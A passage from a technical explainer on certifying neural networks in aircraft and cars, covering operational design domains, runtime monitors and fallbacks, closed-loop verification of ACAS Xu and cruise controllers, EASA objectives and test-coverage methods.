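The proof applies only to inputs in the verified set, so a monitor checks each input against that set, and a fallback takes over when the check fails. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar approach called "runtime assurance", in which a monitor checks the outputs of a function that is too complex to verify in advance. If the outputs cross a predefined threshold, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function.

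In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to a network's inputs and tested it on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The network processes images from a downward-facing camera to detect people on the landing pad. The researchers set separate limits for the aircraft and the network.

| | Aircraft (OD) | Network (ODD) |
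|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The drone can therefore leave the network's ODD during a normal flight. Even the height check requires a calculation, because the satellite receiver gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape. The monitor has to subtract the elevation of the ground, which it looks up in a stored map. An error in the map would shift the boundary that the monitor enforces.

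The fallback is harder to design than the check. In the test flights, the switch only added warnings to a video that an operator watched, whereas a real air taxi would have to abort the landing or fly to another pad. Landing also takes the network out of its ODD once the aircraft descends below 20 metres. The aircraft would have to decide whether to land while still above that height, and it couldn't rely on the network if someone walked onto the pad during the last 20 metres.

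Some fallbacks need more warning than a simple range check gives. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* therefore trains monitors to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

### A rough estimate of the risk

Suppose a system leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of departures. The rate of unnoticed departures is then

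$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ per hour},$$

or one in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times the failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour that Goldman and Tsotsos give for key aircraft components, although not every unnoticed departure would cause an accident.

The estimate counts only unnoticed departures, so it assumes that nothing else goes wrong. The proof has to be correct, the property has to be enough to keep the system safe inside the domain, and the fallback has to work every time. The last assumption can matter more than the miss rate. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of departures, $m$ the share that the monitor misses, $a$ the rate of false alarms and $f$ the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over. The estimate becomes

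$$\lambda m + \big(\lambda (1 - m) + a\big) f.$$

With one false alarm per hour and a fallback that fails once in 10,000 uses, this comes to about 0.00011 per hour. That is eleven times the first estimate, almost entirely because of false alarms, so a monitor that often interrupts a working system can make it more dangerous.

The 1% also has to apply to whole departures, not single pictures. A monitor that misses fog in one picture will probably miss it in the next, so checking ten pictures per second doesn't give it hundreds of independent chances to detect the fog.

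### Checking ranges inside the network

A monitor can directly check whether an input lies in a box or satisfies a few inequalities, but no such list of conditions exists for the images in an ODD. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al., DATE 2020) therefore defines the set over the network's internal activations.

They examined a network from Audi that looks at the road and calculates where the car should go next. One property was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The method has four steps:

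1. Run the training pictures through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output. One neuron might range from −0.1 to 0.6, for example.
2. Train a small second network to recognise a right-hand bend from the values in that layer.
3. Ask a verifier whether any values within the recorded ranges make the second network report a right-hand bend while the main network steers far left.
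4. In service, check that every neuron in the layer stays within its recorded range, and raise a warning if one doesn't.

The verifier analyses only the last few layers, so the millions of neurons before them don't slow it down. When Cheng and colleagues started from the pixels instead and let each take any value, they always got counterexamples that experts rejected, such as pictures without any texture. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose as well, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. These bounds on differences are the same kind of constraint as the limit on the two sensors, applied to values inside the network.

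With these ranges, they could prove that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause.

The recordings came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, so the ranges may well be too narrow for other roads. With the monitor in place, ranges that are too narrow cause extra warnings but don't undermine the proof. The proof also covers any unfamiliar picture that passes the check, because it holds for every combination of values in the ranges. This is an advantage over the learned models of the data described earlier, where a missing winter shadow leaves a gap that nobody notices.

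The second network is the weak point. Suppose fog hides a bend, so the values in the monitored layer look like those for a straight road. The values pass the range check, but the second network doesn't report a bend, so the proof places no limit on the steering. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such an omission $\gamma$ and claim only a statistical guarantee, which holds with probability $1 - \gamma$. For some conditions, $\gamma$ would be large. When they trained a second network to detect traffic in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, probably because the main network had discarded information that it didn't need for steering.

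### How often monitors get it wrong

Early monitors of internal neurons raised far too many alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that, in its strictest setting, flagged about 33% of traffic-sign pictures, although the network misclassified only about 3%. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), a monitor for a vehicle on a track raised a warning on only 0.62% of inputs inside the ODD. A more tolerant version cut this to 0.125% and detected departures such as darkness, ice and a construction site about as often. At ten pictures per second, even 0.125% means a false alarm every 80 seconds on average.

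More recent tests show that a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on what it has to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) measures how many unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. In its best results on three benchmarks, the paper's own method accepted between 14% and 34% on average. On one benchmark of small photographs, the same detector accepted 0.04% of pictures of house numbers, but 19% of pictures of textures and 35% of pictures of places. An engineer therefore can't use a benchmark's miss rate in the risk estimate without knowing which departures from the verified domain will happen in service.

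*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second checked each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training data. The third compared neuron values near the output with ranges recorded from correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures, under a strict definition that required its outline to match the runway closely. The table converts the published results into shares of pictures and errors.

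| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
| Picture statistics | 19.1% | 20% |
| Neuron ranges | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

If a monitor rejected a tenth of the pictures at random, it would catch about a tenth of the errors. The first two monitors caught hardly more errors than random rejection would, while the neuron-range monitor caught about twice as many. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the test set, and pictures that the network had got right made up 31% of the test set. Removing the rejected pictures lowered the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable pictures for safety-critical systems.

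These figures slightly understate how well the position monitor does its job, which is to enforce the ODD. Rejecting a picture from outside the verified set is correct even if the network would have handled it, because no proof covers that picture. But this monitor enforced only part of the ODD, which also requires clear daylight and no fog. The dataset contains no information about weather, so the monitor couldn't check it.

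The other two monitors would have to fill that gap, and their performance on artificially damaged pictures varied a lot. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures. The picture-statistics monitor caught all of these errors, but the neuron-range monitor caught only about 6%. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of pictures, and the two monitors together caught only 29% of those errors.

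The 1% miss rate in the estimate above is therefore optimistic for a camera. Measuring the real rate requires images from outside the domain. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress that having such data is important for designing a monitor rigorously.

### Permitted inputs that never arrive

A network that controls a vehicle affects its own later inputs, so some inputs may satisfy every limit in the ODD and still never occur. Suppose a car's ODD allows gaps to the car ahead from 0 to 200 metres and closing speeds up to 30 metres per second. A verifier searching these ranges could return a counterexample in which the gap is 5 metres, the closing speed is 30 metres per second, and the network accelerates. No output could prevent a crash at that point, but the car never gets into this situation if the network always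 brakes early enough.

Discarding such a counterexample is reasonable if someone can show that the car can't reach it. This requires a model of the car and everything around it, since another driver can suddenly close a gap by changing lanes. The argument also has to be repeated whenever the network changes, because retraining can lead the car into situations that the old network avoided, even though the limits in the ODD stay the same.

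The opposite problem, in which every decision satisfies its property but the sequence of decisions ends in a collision, can also occur and is more dangerous. Property 3 for ACAS Xu requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between advising left and right turns would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would continue almost straight ahead.

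Property 3 doesn't prevent collisions even if the turns are consistent. The two aircraft it describes meet in less than one second, and in that time the strongest turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Researchers usually count two aircraft at about the same height as having a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The networks that satisfy this property therefore can't do anything useful in the situations it describes, and whether they keep the aircraft out of those situations depends on the closed-loop system.

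### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed that closed loop. They used the five input ranges on which the networks were trained, which are the same as those of the MathWorks box. In the system's favour, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed and the intruder flies straight.

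Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, rounds those positions and speeds to a grid, and runs the network at each grid point to see whether it would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier state remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If they are that far apart, the method has found a path from a legitimate starting point to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter without rounding to check whether the original networks also fail.

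They usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one collision, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft, and the network immediately advises a turn, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into danger. The second is worse, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system.

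In a third case, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's angle jumps from −π to π. The jump occurs directly behind the aircraft, at the seam that MathWorks' grids of cells don't cover. Bak and Tran consider it a likely cause of the collision.

These counterexamples are hard to dismiss because it is ordinary for an intruder to fly straight at constant speed, and perfect sensors only make the system's task easier. However, the same favourable assumptions weaken a proof, because a real intruder may turn.

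Bak and Tran proved that the system avoids collisions when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The 600-knot limit in the ACAS Xu standard is about 1,013 feet per second, so nearly all of this range is above the permitted speed. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision, at 964 feet per second. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before the network receives them, not to the original networks.

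Random simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier study of the networks' collision risk, and repeated this 100 times. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The ownship flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those collisions, whereas the backward search found a failure at 964.

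### Deriving the query from a proof about the vehicle

Bak and Tran could search back to the edge of the system's range, but a car on a motorway has no such edge. Most closed-loop tools only follow the car forwards for a limited time, often a few seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) avoids this limit with a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a proof about the vehicle that doesn't involve the network, and derives from it what the network has to do.

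Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a toy car at a distance $p$ in front of a wall. The controller chooses a velocity $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds, with negative values moving the car towards the wall, and the car must never reach $p = 0$. Any controller is safe if it always chooses a velocity with

$$p + T v > 0,$$

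because the car then can't reach the wall before the next decision. If $p$ is positive before a decision, it is still positive at the next one. Engineers call such a condition an invariant, since it stays true however long the system runs. A network $N$ that chooses the velocity is therefore safe if

$$\text{for all } p > 0:\quad p + T\,N(p) > 0.$$

This is an ordinary verification query about a single decision, but it guarantees safety over any number of decisions. The invariant defines the verified set, and the rule for safe velocities defines the acceptable outputs. For example, the network $N(p) = -0.5p$ passes if the controller acts every second, since $p - 0.5p$ is positive, but fails if the controller acts only every three seconds.

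For a car that follows another, the invariant is that it can still stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and the rear car can be relied on for only 5. The front car needs 45 metres to stop and the rear car needs 90. If each car is 5 metres long, their centres must be more than 50 metres apart. A counterexample at these speeds with the centres 20 metres apart lies outside the invariant, so the verifier ignores it. The reason for excluding it comes from physics and doesn't depend on the network or its training data.

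Stopping distances grow with the square of the speed, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the problem into queries that an ordinary verifier can handle. This approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks each one against the exact formula. The check is feasible because a ReLU network is linear in the region around each counterexample. For the collision-avoidance study below, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

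In the first case study, a cruise control, the method either proved safety or listed all the counterexamples within five minutes. The second was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe and found counterexamples for the other six they checked. In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing when the network orders a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

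The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the networks warn the pilot when they should. They also depend on the intruder flying level. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder climbs or descends. A monitor could detect that an intruder has started to climb, but the aircraft can't prevent the climb, and the pilot would need other guidance during the encounter.

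In the third case study, a network steered an airship in gusty wind. It did very well in simulations, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its domain because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. If the ODD permits those gusts, the failures count as counterexamples, however rare the gusts are.

### When the vehicle differs from the model

These closed-loop results replace an assumption about the network's inputs with one about the vehicle and its surroundings. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, show how sensitive the results can be to this new assumption. They analysed a cruise control for five seconds after the car in front brakes, and required it to keep a distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. With the simple linear model of the cars on which the network had been trained, the system was safe if the front car started at 27 metres per second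 or more. When they added a small friction term and switched to a continuous model, the system was unsafe at every starting speed they tried. At 30 metres per second, the friction term changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 metres per second squared, less than 1% of the front car's braking.

Prebet and colleagues found a much cruder mismatch when they applied VerSAILLE to a public case study of motorway driving. The "brake" action in the written specification always slows the car, but in the simulator it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up towards 15 m/s when it "brakes". A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the networks supplied with the case study.

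A newly trained network that brakes directly also failed verification. The paper reports 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment, including one that braking would have avoided.

The proof about the vehicle is still useful when a network fails, because the same rule can serve as a monitor. In service, the system can check each action against the rule and replace an unsafe one with the fallback or with the safe action that the network rates highest. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes a similar approach for camera-based systems. It works out what the rest of the system needs from the perception network's outputs, which the system can then monitor in service, because proving that the outputs meet those needs for the network and all possible surroundings is infeasible.

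A monitor can also check the model itself by testing whether the vehicle and its surroundings behave as the model allows. Prebet and colleagues planned to run this check, and to choose among the safe actions only while it passed. But the simulator differed from the model so often that the check would have switched their safeguard off in most situations. They relaxed it to test only whether the car was still inside the invariant. The safeguard then stayed on, but where the simulator departed from the model, the proof no longer guaranteed that the safeguard's actions were safe.

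## Who sets the bounds and how their completeness is shown

A runtime monitor enforces the limits the developer gives it, and a verifier searches the set the developer specifies, so neither can show that the limits are right. Before the limits can count as evidence, someone outside the development team has to be able to trace each limit to its source and check that no permitted condition is missing.

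The developer proposes the bounds, and a certification authority decides whether the argument for them is good enough. In Europe, EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out what that argument should contain in numbered objectives, with possible ways to meet each one. It is early guidance, and the agency expects to refine it.

### EASA's objectives

These objectives bear most directly on the domain:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
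|---|---|
| CO-04 | Define the operational domain of the whole system, including its limitations and assumptions |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the operational domain where applicable |
| DA-07 | Have experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Validate requirements that arose during development and pass them to the system and safety teams |
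| DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the ODD |
| DM-07 | Check that the data are complete and representative |
| DM-08 | Reassess the ODD and confirm that the test data cover all of it |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the checks covered every pair of ODD parameters for performance, and the whole ODD for stability |
| CM-01 | Keep versions and control changes |

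Under the notes to CO-04 and DA-03, the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another ("correlated ranges"), so an ODD can be narrower than the box around it. If a developer has documented that two sensors never differ by more than 0.2, and the DA-07 experts have accepted this, the developer has a reviewed reason to leave (1, 0) out of the query. This fits Liu's position well. The experts should know the system and the component, but DA-07 doesn't require them to come from outside the company.

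For DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the input space into small boxes and counting the data points in each. It adds that no single method is enough and that most cases need a lot of expert judgement, because developers rarely have reliable information about how often each condition occurs.

A set of tests can satisfy the rule about pairs in LM-16 and still miss most combinations of three inputs. Suppose a network has three inputs, divided into 100, 60 and 32 intervals. A well-chosen set of 6,000 tests can include every pair of intervals from different inputs, but it leaves 97% of the 192,000 three-way combinations untested. These gaps matter because whether two aircraft are on a collision course can depend on three quantities at once: their difference in altitude, how fast it is changing and the time left.

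LM-12 calls for stability across the whole ODD, and a proof would be natural evidence of it. But in its notes on robustness, EASA describes formal methods as promising but apparently "limited to local evaluations". This is no longer quite true for a network with five inputs, since the MathWorks grid covered the whole ACAS Xu input box, although most of its cells remained unproven.

### Rules and standards since 2024

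EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation lasted three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In an interview in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a flight school's head of training lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects.

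The matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are expected in mid-2027.

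The first edition will cover only levels C and D, two of the less critical levels of avionics. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not accept learned components at those levels at first. So no standard yet supports Cofer's suggestion that even the most critical functions could use a network with a simple ODD.

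The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. It agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance and records the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose a level D function for the trial because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data, along with test results. The FAA approved the method but didn't relax its requirements because the network was only one part of a larger program.

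The FAA has reservations about ED-324, which it thinks focuses on the development process rather than the finished network. It has told industry that applicants will have to write requirements for six characteristics of each network and show that the deployed system meets them. One is data completeness, meaning the data must cover the domain of valid inputs. Another is behaviour, which the FAA divides into intended behaviour, for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour, for inputs outside it.

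That second part matters for the dispute about counterexamples because, if an applicant has to write requirements for what the network does outside its ODD, an out-of-domain counterexample could violate one of them. This is close to the critics' second requirement for abnormal inputs. The FAA's position comes from meetings with industry, however, and may have changed since 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

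### Deriving the component's domain from the system's

EASA says what a developer should define but leaves the method open. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose one in five steps:

1. Describe how people will use the system, including scenarios in which it leaves its intended conditions.
2. Define the operational domain of the whole system in a table.
3. Break the system into functions and decide which of them use machine learning.
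4. Derive an ODD for each learned component.
5. Choose the network's inputs and architecture.

In the fourth step, the engineer selects the rows of the system's table that matter to the component and sorts them into physical ranges and conditions that affect how the data are distributed. Next, the engineer converts them into quantities the component can perceive, adds the sensors' characteristics, and looks for missing parameters in standards and existing datasets. Experts then check the result independently.

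The extract below is from the ODD for the PYCASX network that recommends climbs and descents. The last column summarises the basis for each range.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical rate, both aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Operational domain of the system |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 seconds | No row in the system's table |
| Relative altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Calculated from the two rows above |
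| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Assumption taken from earlier research |
| GPS error | None | Assumed to be negligible |

A reviewer can check a table like this line by line. Here the 60 seconds stand out, because the altitude range depends on them and nothing in the system's table gives that number. It may come from the system's radio link, which reaches at least 20 nautical miles, a distance that two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each cover in exactly 60 seconds. But slower aircraft would have more time left at the same distance, so the table should state that 60 seconds is a choice about how far ahead the system looks rather than a physical limit.

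This format also assumes that anything the table doesn't list has no effect on the component, and Werner and colleagues say that developers must validate this assumption. The system's table excludes adverse weather, while the network's table has no weather rows. The engineer therefore has to show either that weather can't affect the network's inputs or that the system is off in bad weather.

A more serious problem is that the table can't express a condition that links several parameters. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that it "can represent only the union of all parameter ranges", which is a box, so EASA's correlated ranges don't fit into it. An engineer who wants to exclude a combination has to document the reason elsewhere, and a reviewer who reads only the table won't see it.

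The framework fully met eight of the 11 requirements that its developers took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. It only partly met the requirement for ODD parameters because EASA also wants the distribution of each parameter, and most of those entries will be empty until someone collects the data. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would let a developer derive an ODD from collected data, and assumed that it has to come from the system's requirements. That seems the safer reading because most recordings have gaps.

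### Counting the combinations that tests have reached

Once the ranges are defined, DM-08 calls for the developer to show that the test data cover them, but doesn't specify how much coverage is enough. In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues, also at the German Aerospace Center, proposed a strict standard under which tests should reach every combination that matters.

The method first groups similar parameters. Type and intensity of precipitation could become a single parameter, for example, as long as the grouping doesn't hide a difference that affects safety. The engineer then sorts dependencies into those that follow from physics and those that only appear in data. Physical dependencies can justify removing combinations of parameter values, while statistical ones mostly help to decide which tests to run first.

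After removing combinations that are impossible or non-critical, the engineer divides each range into intervals. One interval from each parameter makes a bin, and a bin counts as covered if at least one data point from a simulated scenario falls inside it. The goal is

$$\frac{\text{covered bins}}{\text{remaining bins}} = 1.$$

If any bins are empty, the program lists them, and the engineer turns them into new scenarios and repeats the count.

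Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS. They used 100 intervals for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time left and nine for the previous advisory. They didn't need to group the parameters because there were so few. The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows.

| Stage | Bins | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | not reported |
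| Intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory fixed | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Non-critical encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last stage, which is the reduction of about 60% that the paper reports, left 74,415 bins without any data. Nearly two million rows were concentrated in a few thousand bins, and that stage removed 69% of those bins. Coverage was low because the simulations weren't designed to cover the domain, not because the method is at fault. Filling the gaps looks manageable. A simulated encounter moves into a new one-second interval every second, so it can fill up to 60 bins, and in the best case about 1,240 encounters would be enough.

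But most of the reduction happened earlier, when Stefani and colleagues cut the number of bins by 99.7% by fixing two variables. The justification for that step is weaker. They fixed one of the variables, the previous advisory, because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But systems of this kind use a separate network for each previous advisory, so a scenario that fills a bin may test only one of nine networks. Those networks can behave very differently, as Teuber and colleagues found in a similar set.

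The study's ranges are also narrower than those in the table by Werner and colleagues. It allows altitude differences up to 1,500 feet and vertical rates up to 3,200 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 feet and 5,000 feet per minute in the table. Even if the study had let the intruder's rate vary, its ranges would cover only about 6% of the volume defined by the table's ranges. Stefani and colleagues say that they wanted to demonstrate the process and that the numbers are secondary, which is reasonable for a first study. But a developer who reported 100% coverage would have to specify which domain was covered.

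### Why a covered bin is not a verified one

A bin in the VerticalCAS study is 30 feet high, 200 feet per minute wide and one second long. One data point covers it, even if the network gave the wrong advice there and the aircraft collided. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage shows only that a test reached the region. They compare coverage to a model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a bin meets the first of these conditions.

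To verify the bin, the developer would give it to a verifier as a small box and try to prove that the network's advice is acceptable throughout the box. This seems feasible for small networks. With 76,416 bins for each of nine networks, there would be about 690,000 boxes, less than three times as many as MathWorks checked in 16 seconds, although many might remain unproven. The simulations would still be useful, because they can also expose mistakes in the sensors, the aircraft model or the requirement.

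Coverage also depends on the size of the bins. With one bin per parameter, a single scenario would cover the whole domain. Stefani and colleagues want smaller bins where a parameter matters more for safety, but they used equal bins in this study. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the reason for the bin sizes.

### Impossible and non-critical combinations

Removing an impossible combination can't hide a failure, because the network never receives it. Non-critical combinations do reach the network, so to remove one, the developer has to show that nothing the network does there could break the requirement.

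In the last stage of the VerticalCAS study, Stefani and colleagues used two rules to remove bins, all of which belong to encounters that can happen. The first rule is the altitude limit calculated earlier from the maximum rate of climb or descent, so for a level intruder it holds whatever advisory the network gives. This is a strong argument for removing the bins when the property is about collisions.

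The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example because the own aircraft is above the intruder and climbing. The reason given is that the vertical distance between them grows, but it grows only if the own aircraft keeps climbing, and the network can order a descent. Suppose the own aircraft is 300 feet above an intruder in level flight and climbing slowly, with 15 seconds until they pass each other. If the network orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, the own aircraft loses up to 375 feet in that time. Because stopping the climb takes a few seconds, it reaches about the intruder's altitude just as they meet.

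Bak and Tran found a failure like this in the ACAS Xu prototype, where the network turned an aircraft back into danger after it had started to move away. A verifier that skipped diverging encounters could not find such a failure. Skipping them assumes that the network behaves sensibly, which is what the verification should establish.

The second rule also accounts for most of the reduction, because half of the 192,000 bins are diverging encounters. The first rule alone would leave about 153,000 bins, a reduction of 20% instead of 60%. Testing converging encounters first may still be sensible when planning simulations, but the query for a proof should include the diverging ones too.

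### Safeguards against narrowing the domain

A developer can still move a limit after seeing a counterexample. In the earlier taxiing example, the airline wanted to cover crosswinds up to 20 knots, but the proof held only up to 12 and failed at 15.

One safeguard is to fix the domain before the verification that is submitted to the authority. EASA allows developers to refine the ODD during training, so it can't be fixed at the start. Once training is over, the developer can freeze the ODD, the exact query and the bin sizes, and put every later change under CM-01 change control. The examples under that objective include datasets and tools but not the ODD or the query, so a developer should add them.

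The benefit of freezing the domain is that later changes to its bounds are on record. If the limit drops from 20 to 12 knots the day after a counterexample is found at 15, a reviewer can see the change and ask for a reason that doesn't depend on the counterexample. There may be a good reason, and the freeze shouldn't prevent a developer from correcting a real mistake in the bounds. Freezing the domain doesn't make the proof more valid, because a proof that holds up to 12 knots is equally correct whenever someone chose that limit. Test results, by contrast, lose value if the developer picks the tests after seeing the outcomes.

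The developer should also trace each bound to a requirement on the system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) makes this easier by treating the operational domain as a set of requirements. If the system must taxi in winds of 20 knots, a limit of 12 knots is a new requirement, because it comes from the network's performance. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the developer has to send this new requirement to the people responsible for the system and its safety. They then have to decide who steers between 12 and 20 knots.

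A reviewer should follow the trace in both directions. The reviewer starts from the ODD to look for bounds without a basis, such as the 60 seconds in PYCASX, and from the operational domain to look for permitted conditions that no component's ODD covers and no fallback handles. Only the second search reliably finds the missing crosswinds, because each bound in a narrowed ODD can look reasonable by itself.

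Finally, the approved use has to match the domain in the proof. In the tables by Werner and colleagues, "exclude" means that nobody may operate the system in that condition, or that it must switch off. A pilot can obey a crosswind limit but can't judge whether a camera picture has enough contrast for the network, so the contrast limit needs a runtime monitor. Neither a rule nor a monitor can enforce some bounds, such as PYCASX's assumption that the pilot reacts in zero seconds. Its developer would have to replace that value with a realistic range and verify again.

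The match also has to hold when the function's use changes. EASA notes that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another, and asks the developer to re-examine the boundaries of the ODD and collect data for the differences. The old proof still applies if the second airport's conditions all lie inside the verified set. But if crosswinds there reach 18 knots and the proof covers only those up to 12, the airline needs either a new proof or pilots who take over at 12 knots.
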